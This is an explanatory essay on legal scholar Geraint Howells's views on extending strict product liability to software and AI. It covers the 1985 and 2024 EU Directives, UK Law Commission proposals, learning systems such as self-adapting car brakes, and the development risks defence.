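# Geraint Howells on reforming product liability law for AI and digital products

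## Howells's career and the consumer law principles he starts from

Geraint Howells is a legal scholar at the University of Galway in Ireland who works on consumer law and product liability, the part of the law that decides who pays when a product injures someone or damages their property. Since 1985, European law has made producers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. Lawmakers wrote those rules with physical goods in mind, and Howells has argued since the 2010s that the makers of software and AI should be liable on the same terms. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and reform proposals appeared in the United Kingdom in October 2026.

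Howells took his first chair at Sheffield, headed the law schools at Lancaster and Manchester, and served as dean of law at City University of Hong Kong, according to his University of Galway profile. He was then Executive Dean of Galway's College of Business, Public Policy and Law for four years, until Alma McCarthy succeeded him in March 2025, according to the university's announcement. He remains at Galway as Established Professor, the title given in *Prof. Geraint Howells*, the University of Fribourg's profile for a product liability course he teaches. His publications on new technologies cover nanotechnology (2009), 3D printing (2016), and digital products (2017, with Christian Twigg-Flesner and Chris Willett), according to the list in the University of Galway's *Prof Geraint Howells*.

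Outside the university, Howells belonged to the Acquis Group, a body of academics who developed common principles of European contract and tort law, according to a biography published by the European Law Institute, an organisation in Vienna that drafts proposals for law reform. He has also consulted extensively for the EU, the UK government and non-governmental organisations, according to the University of Rijeka's *Geraint Howells*. Two well-known documents on AI liability are by other people. The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies published a report on AI in December 2019. CR-online's *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn., Dec 2019* lists fifteen members of the group's New Technologies Formation, and Howells is not among them. Bernhard Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti led the team that wrote the European Law Institute's 2022 draft of a revised product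 liability directive, according to the institute's *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive*.

### The 1985 Directive

Traditionally, a person hurt by a product could sue its maker in negligence, for failing to take reasonable care. The victim had to prove what the maker knew and did, usually from documents the maker held. Around 1960, many pregnant women took the sedative thalidomide for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects. The disaster showed how hard it could be to prove negligence, and Howells (2018), in *Product Liability*, traces the European reform to it. Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) made producers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof that they had been careless. The United Kingdom implemented the directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

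Even under strict liability, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective under Article 6 if it does not offer "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what uses could reasonably be expected, and when it went into circulation. The definition is circular, as Howells conceded in *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability* (1999), and gives courts little guidance on how much safety people are entitled to expect.

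That article is an early attempt to apply the Directive to faulty computing, and its example helps explain the rules. Many computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail on 1 January 2000. If a chip in a piece of medical equipment failed at midnight and a patient was harmed as a result, the producer might escape liability in negligence by showing that the rest of its industry had taken the same approach, unless the whole industry had behaved unreasonably. Under the Directive, the court asks whether the equipment itself was as safe as people could expect. Howells thought that it was not, because the bug served no purpose in the product's use and cost little to remove once recognised. But he added that courts tend to apply the standard of reasonable care strictly, so the difference between the two regimes "may in fact be more theoretical than real". If so,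 extending strict liability to a new class of products will change the result in fewer cases than one might expect, and much of the benefit to victims will be that they don't have to investigate the producer's conduct.

In this example, both the equipment maker and the chip maker would probably be liable for the patient's injury. Under the Directive, a producer can be the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a component, a firm that sells the product under its own brand, or whoever imports it into the European Community. A supplier is also liable if it fails to tell the victim within a reasonable time who made or imported the product, or who supplied it to them.

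The Directive makes producers pay only for death, personal injury and damage to private property, not for damage to the defective product itself. Howells pointed out the anomaly that a chip maker need not pay for a machine its chip has ruined, even though another company built the machine, because the law treats the assembled article as a single product. The cost of checking and repairing equipment before anything went wrong would most likely count as purely economic loss and fall outside the Directive. Claims expire ten years after the product is supplied, which ruled out anything supplied before 1990. Producers also have defences. The most disputed is the development risks defence, which covers defects that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed.

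The Directive's preamble presents liability without fault, which applies even to a producer who took every care, as the only adequate way to reach "a fair apportionment of the risks inherent in modern technological production". There is also an economic argument: a producer can insure against accidents and spread the cost over all its customers through the price, whereas a single victim cannot. The price then also reflects the harm the product does. Howells accepted these reasons but noted that they justify more liability than the Directive imposes. Applied consistently, they would make producers pay for risks that nobody could have known about and for risks that it was reasonable to run, and most strict liability regimes stop short of both. Within this compromise, Howells prefers the consumer's side. In the 2018 article, which compares two High Court decisions, he favours a regime that applies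 a realistic model of what consumers expect.

### Consumer values and new technology

Howells (2019), in *Protecting Consumer Protection Values in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, sets these rules in a wider account of consumer law. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a label for technologies that blur the lines between the physical, the digital and the biological. Howells argues that it requires no radical overhaul of the law for most ordinary consumer transactions. He calls this message undramatic and suspects that lawyers and academics have reasons to prefer a more exciting one. As a cautionary example, he cites the millennium bug, which was the subject of many hours of consultancy and many academic papers, including his own, before the date passed almost without incident.

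Howells starts from what consumers need. He names the core values of European consumer law as clear information, fair marketing and contract terms, protection of reasonable expectations of quality and safety, effective enforcement, and accessible redress. Someone who books a taxi through an app wants much the same protection as someone who phones for one. He reasons that if consumers' needs have not changed, a new means of supply does not by itself justify changing the level of protection.

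His second point is that many of the rules state broad standards, which courts can apply to things the drafters never saw. But detailed rules for a particular technology may be out of date soon after they take effect, and regulators may lack the expertise to write them well. For example, he says that rewriting contract law for the blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger, would make little sense if the blockchain then changed form or disappeared.

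The article's best evidence comes from sales law, which legislators had already adapted to digital content. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 and the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 both modelled their digital content rules on the rules for selling goods. The Directive keeps the requirement that what the consumer receives must conform to the contract, but a service supplied over a period must conform throughout, whereas the law tests goods at the time of supply. The first remedy is always for the supplier to fix the fault, since all software has bugs and a bug that is fixed need not count as a breach. The Directive also protects people who provide personal data instead of paying money. Some had thought this question very difficult, but Howells calls it, in hindsight, "a non-problem".

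From this he concludes that anyone who wants to reduce consumer protection for the sake of a new technology should have to meet "a high threshold premised on consumer welfare gains". Neither the convenience of a new business model nor the fact that something is technically possible is enough. Howells accepts that law can obstruct useful inventions. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk sixty yards ahead of a vehicle, and Parliament took 31 years to repeal the rule. But he thinks the danger now is too little consumer protection, because governments compete for technology investment and listen to the companies that bring it.

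This part of the case is weaker than the part about sales law. Howells writes that innovative industries have repeatedly asked for special treatment under product liability law and have all managed without it, and he points to pharmaceuticals as a comparably complex product. But he gives no figures for products that firms delayed or abandoned, which an opponent of strict liability would want to see. He also requires a proposal to cut protection to show a benefit to consumers, while a proposal to extend it needs only to fit existing values. Howells defends this asymmetry by treating those values as self-evident conditions of a healthy market economy in Europe, and by appealing to George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons". Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will not pay for quality, and basic legal guarantees give them the confidence to do so. This is a good reason to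 have some consumer protection, but it does not establish how much, and a reader who ranks innovation higher than European lawmakers do could accept Akerlof's point and still set a lower threshold for cutting protection.

### Coherentism and its exceptions

Legal scholars, including Roger Brownsword, distinguish two attitudes to reform. Coherentists clarify concepts, remove inconsistencies and fill gaps while keeping to the existing body of law. Regulatory instrumentalists start from a policy goal and write whatever rules will reach it, with less concern for how those rules fit existing law. Howells places himself nearer to coherentism, for practical reasons. He argues that if the goals of consumer policy are still the right ones, the law that already serves them is the natural place to start, and that familiar rules give consumers enough certainty to try new markets.

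He allows exceptions where a new actor has no real equivalent in the old law, and his main example is online platforms. A shopping centre's landlord is not liable for what the shops sell, but a platform may set prices, take payment and handle complaints. Making platforms share liability would, in his words, be "a bold example of regulatory instrumentalism". He is also open to reviewing the public regulation of trades that the sharing economy has disrupted. For instance, a cap on the number of taxi licences may no longer serve a purpose, but checks that cars are roadworthy and insured still do. Any such review should cover both old and new businesses, so that a company cannot escape a rule by operating through an app.

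The two attitudes are less distinct than the terms imply. Howells regards bringing software within product liability as at most an adaptation of traditional rules, but a developer who had never faced strict liability would experience it as a new policy. He also admits that his reading of the 1985 Directive may be too optimistic, and that this may explain why consumer groups were asking for reform in 2018 while businesses were content to wait to see how courts applied the existing text. This is awkward for a coherentist who wants to protect consumers, because courts can extend open-textured rules to new products only when someone brings a case, and until then the uncertainty mostly favours the defendant.

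### Second thoughts in "AI and Consumers"

Howells is noticeably less sure of himself in the later *AI and Consumers*, where he introduces a collection of essays he helped edit after hosting a conference in Galway. He admits to a heightened sense of being an imposter on the subject. He stands by his call to protect traditional consumer values. A long stay in Asia had strengthened this conviction, because he found consumer law less developed there and technology a far stronger political force. But he now finds it obvious that the future may require "at least some changes to the consumer protection landscape".

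Howells counts at least a dozen uncertainties in the book's chapters. Some concern what AI is, what it can do, and what people want it to do. Others are legal, such as whether old rules can apply or adapt, which kinds of damage victims should be compensated for, and what responsibilities fall on new actors. The rest concern enforcement and the work of lawyers. The contributors raise many of these doubts, and Howells does not resolve all of them. He mentions proposals for a compensation fund, for legal personhood for AI entities, and for liability for psychological harm, but does not commit to any of them.

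One of the difficulties Howells relays bears on the 2019 argument. The Digital Content Directive, his earlier example of successful adaptation, bases some of its criteria for products on objective measures, such as what is normal for products of that type. With an opaque AI system, it may be impossible to find out what choices the developer made, and expectations of such systems have not yet settled. "You cannot assess that which you do not know", Howells writes. A court can apply a broad standard flexibly only if it has the facts and a benchmark to measure them against, and here it may have neither. Howells suggests that technical standards and codes of practice could in time supply the benchmark, provided the process of writing them is well governed.

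He does not conclude that legislators should start afresh, because regulating too quickly can hold back innovation, courts can be inventive, and the existing tools may be enough. He also does not assume that new legislation will be tidier than the old. The EU's AI Act has an unclear relationship with consumer law, and he expects well-advised technology companies to exploit even slight ambiguities. He is less patient than in his 2019 article, where he advised waiting for a technology to settle before meeting every demand for reform. In the chapter, he warns that "time may not be on our side" and wants society to begin working out now what conduct it expects where AI is concerned.

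## Whether software and AI count as products

The 1985 Directive applies only to products, which it defines as movable things and electricity. Software can be built into a machine, downloaded, or run on a company's server and used remotely. The less it is tied to a physical object, the less certain it is that the Directive covers it. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 raises the same difficulty because it uses the word "goods". The Directive's mention of electricity doesn't settle whether software is covered, because it shows both that an intangible thing can be a product and that the drafters thought they had to name electricity to include it.

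Embedded software is the easiest case, because a car whose braking software fails is unsafe, and a car is plainly a movable thing. Howells argues in *Consumers and AI* that the final producer is already responsible for such software, but that the law should clarify whether the software company is separately liable. Many others wanted more certainty even for embedded software. In 2018 the Law Commission, a public body that recommends law reform, and its Scottish counterpart asked whether the rules needed review for software installed in automated vehicles. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019), 53 of 87 respondents said yes.

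English judges had already struggled in contract cases with downloaded software, which has no physical carrier. Howells, Twigg-Flesner and Willett explain in *Protecting the Values of Consumer Law in the Digital Economy* that courts sometimes treated a program on a disc as part of the goods. Without a disc, the contract might be one for services, under which the supplier owed only reasonable care, or a contract of its own kind with an implied promise that the program was fit for its purpose. In 2018 the Court of Appeal reversed a High Court ruling that software counted as "goods" under the rules on commercial agents. On this approach, liability for the same faulty program could depend on whether it came on a disc.

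Online services are the hardest to classify as products under the 1985 Directive, because the customer receives no copy of the program and the Directive does not cover services as such.

### The argument for including software

The same three scholars argued in 2017 that courts could reasonably read the 1985 Directive as covering software that does more than provide information. Their later paper on 3D printing sets out the reasoning in steps, starting with why consumers need protection. Consumers are less able than businesses to bear a loss, and they can rarely judge a design in advance or bargain for a guarantee. The scholars call the policy of protecting people in this position the "need ethic".

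They then argue that digital products leave consumers no better placed, and perhaps worse, because the risks are less familiar. Online reviews give buyers information they used to lack, but reviewers are rarely experts, they often write before a hidden defect has appeared, and some are paid for praise.

The law normally makes a person who gives bad advice liable only for negligence. The authors think this is justified because whoever relies on the advice has decided how far to trust it and what to do. Someone who loads a design file into a 3D printer makes no such judgement, because the file directly controls the machine. The authors conclude that a faulty file should carry the same liability as a faulty physical component.

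Sales law provides the precedent, since the Consumer Rights Act 2015 already requires digital content, like goods, to be of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose, however careful the seller was. But these duties protect only the buyer, and they are of little use if the seller is insolvent. Someone who received a program as a gift, or a bystander it injured, has no contract to rely on. Strict liability in tort fills this gap for physical goods, and Howells and colleagues want it to do the same for digital content. They present this as a clarification or a small extension by analogy, and note that Australian consumer law already counts software as goods.

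The parallel with sales law is good evidence that courts can apply a strict standard to code, but it helps less in deciding how far liability to people outside the contract should extend. The 3D-printing paper recommends that product liability should clearly apply to "digital content", a term that in sales law covers e-books and films as well as programs. Yet the paper's reason for treating information leniently would exclude most of an e-book. The argument therefore depends on whether code can be separated from information, a question sales law never had to settle.

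### Software that acts and content that informs

In his 2019 article, Howells favours treating software as a product at least where it "does more than merely provide information and affects actions".

An e-book is easy to classify as information rather than a product. A foraging guide that calls a poisonous mushroom edible might kill someone, but only if a reader believes it and picks the mushroom. According to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in the 2021 *Krone* case, when it refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper.

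A navigation app is harder to classify. Directions on a screen inform a driver, who can see that the road ends at a river, but in a self-driving car the same directions steer the vehicle. If "affects actions" means making a machine do something, the app is a product only when it steers the car. If it also means influencing what people do, the app is a product in both cases, but so is the foraging guide. The reasoning about the 3D printer supports the narrower reading, although a driver on an unfamiliar motorway at night does not weigh each instruction as a reader weighs a book.

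The line works worst for a chatbot that gives medical advice. Suppose a woman describes a changing mole and the chatbot tells her not to worry. She reads the answer and decides for herself not to see a doctor, so the narrower reading treats the answer as information and she must prove negligence. That result is odd because the answer concerned her own symptoms and she had no means of checking it. Howells wrote before such chatbots were widely used.

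The European Law Institute instead distinguishes information that a system merely displays from information that its own functions produce. Its example is a horseradish poultice for a skin complaint, which should be left on for eight minutes. If a user of a social media platform mistypes this as eight hours and the platform shows the post unaltered, the post is like a newspaper article. But if the platform's AI composes the recipe and gets the time wrong, the software has caused the injury. The same applies if there are several versions of the recipe and a badly trained algorithm shows only the one with the longest time. An app that examines photographs of a user's skin and misses a cancer is also a product, in the Institute's view.

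This approach handles the chatbot better, but it abandons the reason Howells and his co-authors gave for treating information leniently. Someone who follows the AI's recipe exercises just as much judgement as someone who follows the mistyped post. The reason for treating them differently must be that the AI's developer built the system that made the mistake and can correct it. The user's decision still matters in court, since the Institute warns that causation may be hard to prove where the output only prompted someone to act.

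### A faulty design file

Suppose a designer sells a file for a replacement bicycle brake lever. A customer prints the lever at home and lends the bicycle to a friend, who is hurt when the lever snaps. The friend bought nothing and so has no claim in contract.

The maker of the printer or the plastic is strictly liable if that product was defective, because both are ordinary goods. If the file was at fault, because the design was weak or the data had become corrupted, the 1985 rules give no clear answer, and the friend may have to prove that the designer was negligent. The customer who made the lever has a defence, because they did not make it in business or for profit, so perhaps nobody is strictly liable for harm caused by a faulty file.

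If the customer instead takes the file to a commercial printing shop, the shop makes the lever and is therefore a producer. It is liable to the friend whether the fault lay in the file, the printer or the material, even if it had never seen the file before. Howells and colleagues accept that this may seem unfair, but reply that ordinary retailers are also strictly liable to their customers for goods they did not design and could not test. A shop can limit its liability for poor quality by warning that it promises only a faithful print of the file. Howells and colleagues doubt that a warning would defeat a claim for injury, because courts would probably insist on a basic level of safety.

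Many people who design such files are hobbyists. The authors use an example from an article by Osborn, in which a student posts a design online for five dollars. She sells one copy in the first three months, to her mother, and 20,000 in the next three, when she does nothing but study. Sales law imposes its strict duties only on a "trader", and the authors would decide whether she is one by looking at how often she posts designs, how many different ones she offers and whether she advertises. Unexpected success alone would not make her a trader. Product liability law is harsher because its defence protects only producers who act neither in business nor for profit, so the student could be liable from the first sale.

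Howells defends this result as a "bright line rule". He admits that businesses are usually held liable because they can absorb the loss, and that most hobbyists cannot. But he thinks any other boundary would be very hard to define, especially online, where a design can become popular overnight, and he notes that EU law made no exception even for craftsmen. He writes, "Those seeking financial compensation must expect to face potential liability". He and his co-authors also considered a middle category of "micro-producer", whose liability would be capped at a few hundred or a few thousand pounds, but were not persuaded because courts would then have two uncertain boundaries to apply instead of one. They suggest a campaign to warn hobbyists of the risk.

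The rule is useful to a designer, who can tell in advance when it applies. It is less useful to the injured friend, who may win a judgment against a student with no insurance or savings. Howells recognises this and looks to online platforms as a better source of compensation. Charging money cannot be the whole test either, because a company may give an app away and earn its income from advertising. The existing rule covers that company because it acts in the course of business.

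### Deterrence and services

Software developers object that strict liability will deter them. A small firm can sell a cheap program to a great many people, who will run it on devices and in circumstances the firm never tested. One serious defect could then cost more than the program ever earned, so the firm might not release it.

Howells and colleagues reply that innovative industries have managed under strict liability, a point Howells repeated in 2019. They note that the biotechnology industry thrived without the negligence-only rule its advocates called for around 1990. Manufacturers are also making more and more consumer goods with 3D printers, even though strict liability already applies to those goods.

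This evidence is stronger for printed goods than for software, because the makers of printed goods grew while clearly subject to liability. Software companies grew while it was unclear whether the 1985 Directive applied to them, so their success does not show how they would have fared under it. Biotechnology is also an imperfect comparison, because a company that can finance years of drug trials can usually buy insurance, while a developer working alone may not be able to. The reply makes it unlikely that strict liability would cripple the software industry as a whole, but it does not settle what would happen to the smallest developers.

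Another objection is that strict liability suits services badly. The law has traditionally required only reasonable care from someone like a doctor, who cannot promise that a treatment will work. The authors answer that a printing shop is different because it only has to follow the file correctly with the right materials, and it can often check the result. That is persuasive for printing but harder to apply to AI, because a chatbot's answers are hard to predict and nobody at the company reads each one before the user does. By the authors' criterion, a chatbot is closer to the doctor than to the printing shop. Howells would have to rely instead on his argument about systems that learn, which is that the producer chose to release something unpredictable and should bear the risk.

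### The 2024 Directive and the British proposals

EU legislators have largely adopted Howells's position on what counts as a product. The 2024 Directive lists software and "digital manufacturing files" as products. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include AI systems as an example of software, which counts as a product whether it is supplied on a device, through the cloud or by subscription. The friend with the broken brake lever could therefore bring a strict liability claim against a commercial designer. Information is still not a product, and the recitals give the content of e-books and the mere source code of software as examples.

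The Directive departs from Howells's position on "related services". These are digital services so closely connected to a product that it could not perform one of its functions without them, such as the supply of live traffic data to a navigation system. They count as components if the manufacturer controls them, which includes agreeing to let someone else supply them. Wrong traffic data can therefore make a navigation system defective, even though the data only inform the driver.

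Free and open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, falls outside the Directive if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the code into a commercial product is liable for it, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Howells would similarly protect hobbyists who charge nothing. But under the Directive, an activity can be commercial without payment if it has "an economic or business character", which covers a free app funded by advertising. Howells's rule is clearer than this wording about a student who has sold one file to her mother.

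The least settled boundary is between software supplied online, which is a product, and a genuine service, which is not. The European Law Institute, whose authors include Twigg-Flesner, suggests asking who is using the software. Someone who buys a car uses it, whereas a taxi passenger receives a service from a company that uses a car. For software, the Institute would look at who chose the program for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who first checks the output. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to attempt suicide is a product on this test, because the user does all four. If a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer, the developer has supplied a product and the hospital provides a service.

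Social media feeds are less straightforward, because the platform's own software decides what each user sees. The Institute relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 case in which one Danish hospital made a defective fluid for use in another hospital under the same ownership. The Court of Justice treated the fluid as a product although the patient was receiving a medical service. By analogy, a platform could be liable as the manufacturer of content moderation software it wrote itself, but not of software it bought from someone else, just as a French hospital escaped product liability in 2011 for a heated mattress that another company had made. The Institute concedes that the Court might refuse to extend *Veedfald* to software so closely tied to a service.

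The 2024 Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) therefore covered whether to widen the British definition of a product to include software. In its consultation paper, published on 8 October 2026, the Commission provisionally proposes widening the definition to include software and AI systems, whether they come in a physical object or digitally. The law would also treat a download as a form of supply.

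The British proposal covers platforms more directly than the EU text does. According to the Law Commission's project page, the new definition would include the "design components and features of social media and other online platforms". Someone harmed by the design of a feed would then not need to rely on an analogy with a hospital's fluid. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027. Unless Parliament changes the law, a person in Britain injured by a downloaded program must still persuade a court that the program counts as "goods".

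## When a system that learns is defective, and whether unknown risks excuse its maker

Suppose a car's automatic emergency brake works well on the day of sale and adapts to the roads its owner uses. On a narrow lane near the owner's home, it keeps braking for overhanging branches, and the driver overrides it each time. After a year, it has learned not to brake for shapes at the edge of the road, and it fails to brake for a cyclist. Under the 1985 Directive, courts ask how safe people could expect the product to be when the producer put it into circulation. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the car was safe when sold and became dangerous later.

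Howells foresaw this argument in his 2019 article. He answers that the defect was present from the start, because it was the potential for risky behaviour to develop. The manufacturer knew of that potential when it chose a system that learns, and he thinks producers should take responsibility for "what you place outside your control". He compares choosing such a system to releasing a substance without knowing how it will react.

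### The potential for harm as a defect

Taken literally, this answer would make every learning product defective on the day of sale, since any system that learns might learn something dangerous. Howells narrows it by asking whether the manufacturer designed the system to avoid dangerous choices, since it should foresee that the system may go wrong. He cites guidelines from an EU expert group that recommend human oversight and a fallback plan. On this view, the car is defective because its design did not limit what the brake could learn. The manufacturer could, for example, have set a minimum braking response to anything the size of a person.

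The narrower version is more plausible, but it turns the court's attention back to the manufacturer's choices, because asking which limits the designer should have set is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. The cyclist still has to show only that a car without the limit was less safe than people could expect, not that a reasonable manufacturer would have thought of the limit.

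European case law gives some support to the idea that a potential fault can be enough to make a product defective. Jervis (2015), in *What defect?*, reads the Court of Justice's *Boston Scientific* ruling on implanted heart devices as suggesting that a product may be defective without proof of a fault in each individual case. Howells does not cite the ruling at this point, and the parallel is limited because engineers can identify a fault in a production series and estimate how many units have it, but may have no idea what a particular brake will learn.

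Howells applies the same test of expected safety to faults that do not come from learning. He says people may put up with bugs that annoy them but not with bugs that threaten their safety. This is his reply to the argument a producer might make that people expect less of software because they know it all has bugs. Similarly, he considers a connected product defective if it lacks adequate protection against hacking, because everyone knows that criminals may intercept messages between such products.

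Howells gives the example of My Friend Cayla, a talking doll. A stranger in the street could speak through the doll without touching it and try to coax a child outside. Some regulators doubted that the doll broke toy safety rules, because they regarded security and safety as different things. Howells thinks the weakness made the doll less safe than people could expect, and that requiring anyone speaking through the doll to touch it first would have been a simple fix. He does not treat every security breach as a defect, so a leak of customers' email addresses would probably not count. Similarly, under Article 7(2)(f) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety.

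### How safe an automated car must be

Howells expects the law to change little while a driver still supervises the car. The driver will often remain responsible, as a pilot does when the autopilot is on, and the manufacturer is liable for a part that malfunctions. Much depends on how the manufacturer presents the car, because advertising that it will drive itself raises the safety people can expect, while an instruction to keep watching the road lowers it.

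A fully automated car could carry a child or a drunk adult alone, and its manufacturer would then be the natural defendant. Howells suggests that such a car should probably be at least as safe as one with a human driver. A higher standard might be reasonable, because one argument for adopting automated cars is that they are safer.

Howells does not say which human driver he has in mind, or whether the comparison concerns all the cars on the road or one accident. Suppose automated cars kill 60 people where human drivers would have killed 100, but 10 of the 60 died in situations almost any driver would have handled. The cars as a group meet the standard, yet the families of those 10 people have a good case. The realistic model of consumer expectations that Howells prefers seems to favour the families, because few people would expect a car to hit someone standing in plain view, whatever its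 overall record.

English courts have not settled whether the lives saved should count at all. Early judgments refused to weigh a product's benefits against its risks, but later ones allowed it. Howells returned to the question in *Products in a Pandemic* (2020), written with Marcus Pilgerstorfer, Peter Feldschreiber and Duncan Fairgrieve. The paper suggests that courts could often look at warnings instead, because a patient who knows about a rare side effect can decide whether to run the risk. That works for medicines but not for cars, since a pedestrian never sees the warning.

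An automated car may also need a rule for choosing between victims when it cannot avoid a collision. Howells thinks people can expect no more than a reasonable choice. He suggests that society could agree on rules in advance and protect manufacturers that follow them. Current law gives manufacturers less protection than this. According to *Products in a Pandemic*, English judges treat regulatory approval as evidence of safety, sometimes powerful evidence, but not as an automatic defence. Under Article 11(1)(d) of the 2024 Directive, compliance with legal requirements excuses a manufacturer only if complying caused the defect.

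### The development risks defence

Even if the cyclist shows that the car was defective, the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have known that the brake would learn to ignore people. The development risks defence, in Article 7(e) of the 1985 Directive, excuses a producer who can prove this.

This defence was a political compromise. According to *Products in a Pandemic*, the European Commission left it out of its original draft, but member states that wanted to protect innovative industries forced it in. Each state could then decide whether to adopt it. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes the defence as a concession to industry, along with the rule that courts judge a product as of the time of sale. In return, Wagner writes, industry accepted a law, which the law's supporters could call strict liability.

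Howells argues that the defence should not protect the makers of AI. He accepts that a manufacturer may have been unable to predict a system's particular choice, but argues that it knew the source of the risk because it knew that AI can make wrong choices. The manufacturer can stop selling the product, do more research, or accept the liability and perhaps insure against it, and it should bear the cost if it goes on selling.

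Howells cites a dispute over British law as his authority. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 excuses a producer if makers of similar products could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The Commission had not pointed to any British judgment that read the Act in this way, and the Act required courts to interpret it in line with the Directive.

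The Court nevertheless described the defence in strict terms. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge that existed, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the particular producer knew. According to *Products in a Pandemic*, Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, thought that a single scientist's opinion could defeat the defence if it later proved correct. But he would not expect a European producer to know of research published only in a local Chinese journal in Manchuria.

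The case supports Howells less firmly than he suggests. He attributes the producer's choice between research and insurance to the Court's approach, but that reasoning is in the Advocate General's Opinion, not the judgment. The Advocate General also said that producers should bear foreseeable risks but not development risks, because nobody can quantify the latter. A car manufacturer could argue that a learning system's future behaviour is a development risk.

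The European Court of Justice asked whether the producer could have discovered "the existence of the defect", so whether the defence succeeds depends on what the defect is. If it is the potential to learn dangerous behaviour, the manufacturer knew about it and the defence fails. If it is the lack of a particular limit on learning, the court must ask whether anyone could have discovered that the car needed that limit. Howells's argument about the defence therefore depends on his broader account of defect, under which every learning product would be defective.

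### Whether knowing the source of a risk is enough

Every drug company knows that a new medicine may have unexpected side effects. If such general knowledge defeats the defence, the defence protects almost nobody who develops a new technology, and the member states that insisted on it gained very little. Howells's comparison of AI to an unpredictable substance makes this objection harder to answer, because a new drug also fits that description.

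His earlier work is also more generous to producers. In his 1999 article on the millennium bug, Howells traced how knowledge of a risk develops, from before anyone discovers it to when most experts accept it. He regarded a risk as undiscovered until someone put the available facts together, and wrote that industry could not be expected to take undiscovered risks into account. He read *Commission v United Kingdom* as removing the defence once researchers had discovered a risk and made their findings available. On that reading, the manufacturer would keep the defence if nobody had noticed that this type of brake could learn to ignore cyclists.

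Ten years later, *Product Liability for nanotechnology* (2009) distinguished three kinds of risk in materials engineered at a very small scale: risks that are totally unexpected, risks that are possible but still unexpected, and defects that people already suspect, perhaps because a similar product has caused trouble. Howells concluded that the less anyone knows about a risk, the more likely a product containing it is to be defective, a conclusion he called perhaps startling. But he thought that scientific uncertainty might leave "some leeway" for the defence. Makers of these materials presumably also knew that their products could behave in unexpected ways, so Howells needs a reason to treat AI more strictly.

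One possible reason is that a drug's composition stays the same after sale, whereas the manufacturer of a learning system has deliberately sold something that will change. Another is that software is easier to test. A company can copy braking software and run it through thousands of simulated years of driving, but it cannot do the same with a drug and human patients.

How much testing matters depends on what makes a defect discoverable, which *Products in a Pandemic* describes as the most difficult question about the defence. On one view, the producer keeps the defence until someone makes the creative leap of connecting the facts and testing the idea. On the other, which Pilgerstorfer and Pugh had defended, the producer loses it as soon as discovery is possible. The article leaves the question open but accepts that a producer cannot rely on its failure to run an available test. If a simulated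 year on narrow lanes would have revealed the brake problem, the manufacturer loses, and the cyclist does not need Howells's more general argument.

A fault that appears only after a rare series of events is harder to judge. A simulation could reproduce it once someone knew what to look for, but that relies partly on hindsight, and the article urges caution about using hindsight to connect facts that nobody had thought were related.

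The law on manufacturing faults offers Howells better support than *Commission v United Kingdom* does. The German Supreme Court refused to apply the defence to a flawed bottle of carbonated mineral water. A bottler knows that some bottles will fail, even though it cannot tell which. Similarly, a manufacturer that knows its cameras sometimes miss cyclists should not escape liability just because it could not predict when. This reasoning is much weaker where a system fails in a way nobody has seen before. Even for manufacturing faults, Mr Justice Burton suggested in *A v National Blood Authority* that the defence might be available the first time a fault of that type occurred.

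Howells's conclusion is therefore convincing for familiar types of failure and doubtful for new ones. The brake failure is probably a familiar type, because an engineer who lets a system learn from being overridden can foresee that it may become too cautious about braking. Howells's 1999 position on new types of failure was more straightforward. He implicitly accepted that the defence sometimes protects producers and wanted legislators to abolish it, because courts can already consider the needs of innovative industries when they decide how much safety people are entitled to expect.

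### The cyclist's claim under each Directive

If the manufacturer placed the car on the market before 9 December 2026, the 1985 Directive governs the claim, even if the accident happens in 2030. National procedure determines how much of the car's data the cyclist can obtain to prove her case. She may not need scientific proof. *Products in a Pandemic* explains that in *W v Sanofi*, a vaccine case, the Court of Justice allowed claimants to rely on circumstantial evidence if it was serious, specific and consistent. Reports of similar failures in other cars might therefore help her.

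The manufacturer could then argue that the defect probably arose after sale or, as a separate defence, that nobody could have discovered it. The wording of the 1985 Directive allows a court to reject both arguments, as Howells would, or to dismiss the claim on the view that the car was safe when sold and changed later.

Howells made his argument five years before the EU adopted the 2024 Directive, so any match between the two is inferred from their texts. They match closely on learning. Article 7(2)(c) of the Directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects it. Under Article 7(2)(e), if the manufacturer retains control after sale, the relevant time for judging defectiveness is when that control ends. Article 4(5) defines control to include the ability to supply software updates. A court can therefore judge the brake as it was at the time of the accident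 if the manufacturer can still update the car.

Article 11(1)(c) keeps the defence that the defect arose after sale, but Article 11(2) withdraws it where the defect was caused by software, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, within the manufacturer's control. This fills a gap Howells identified in 2019, when he observed that only negligence law required producers to look after a product after selling it and suggested that they might need a continuing duty to monitor and update it.

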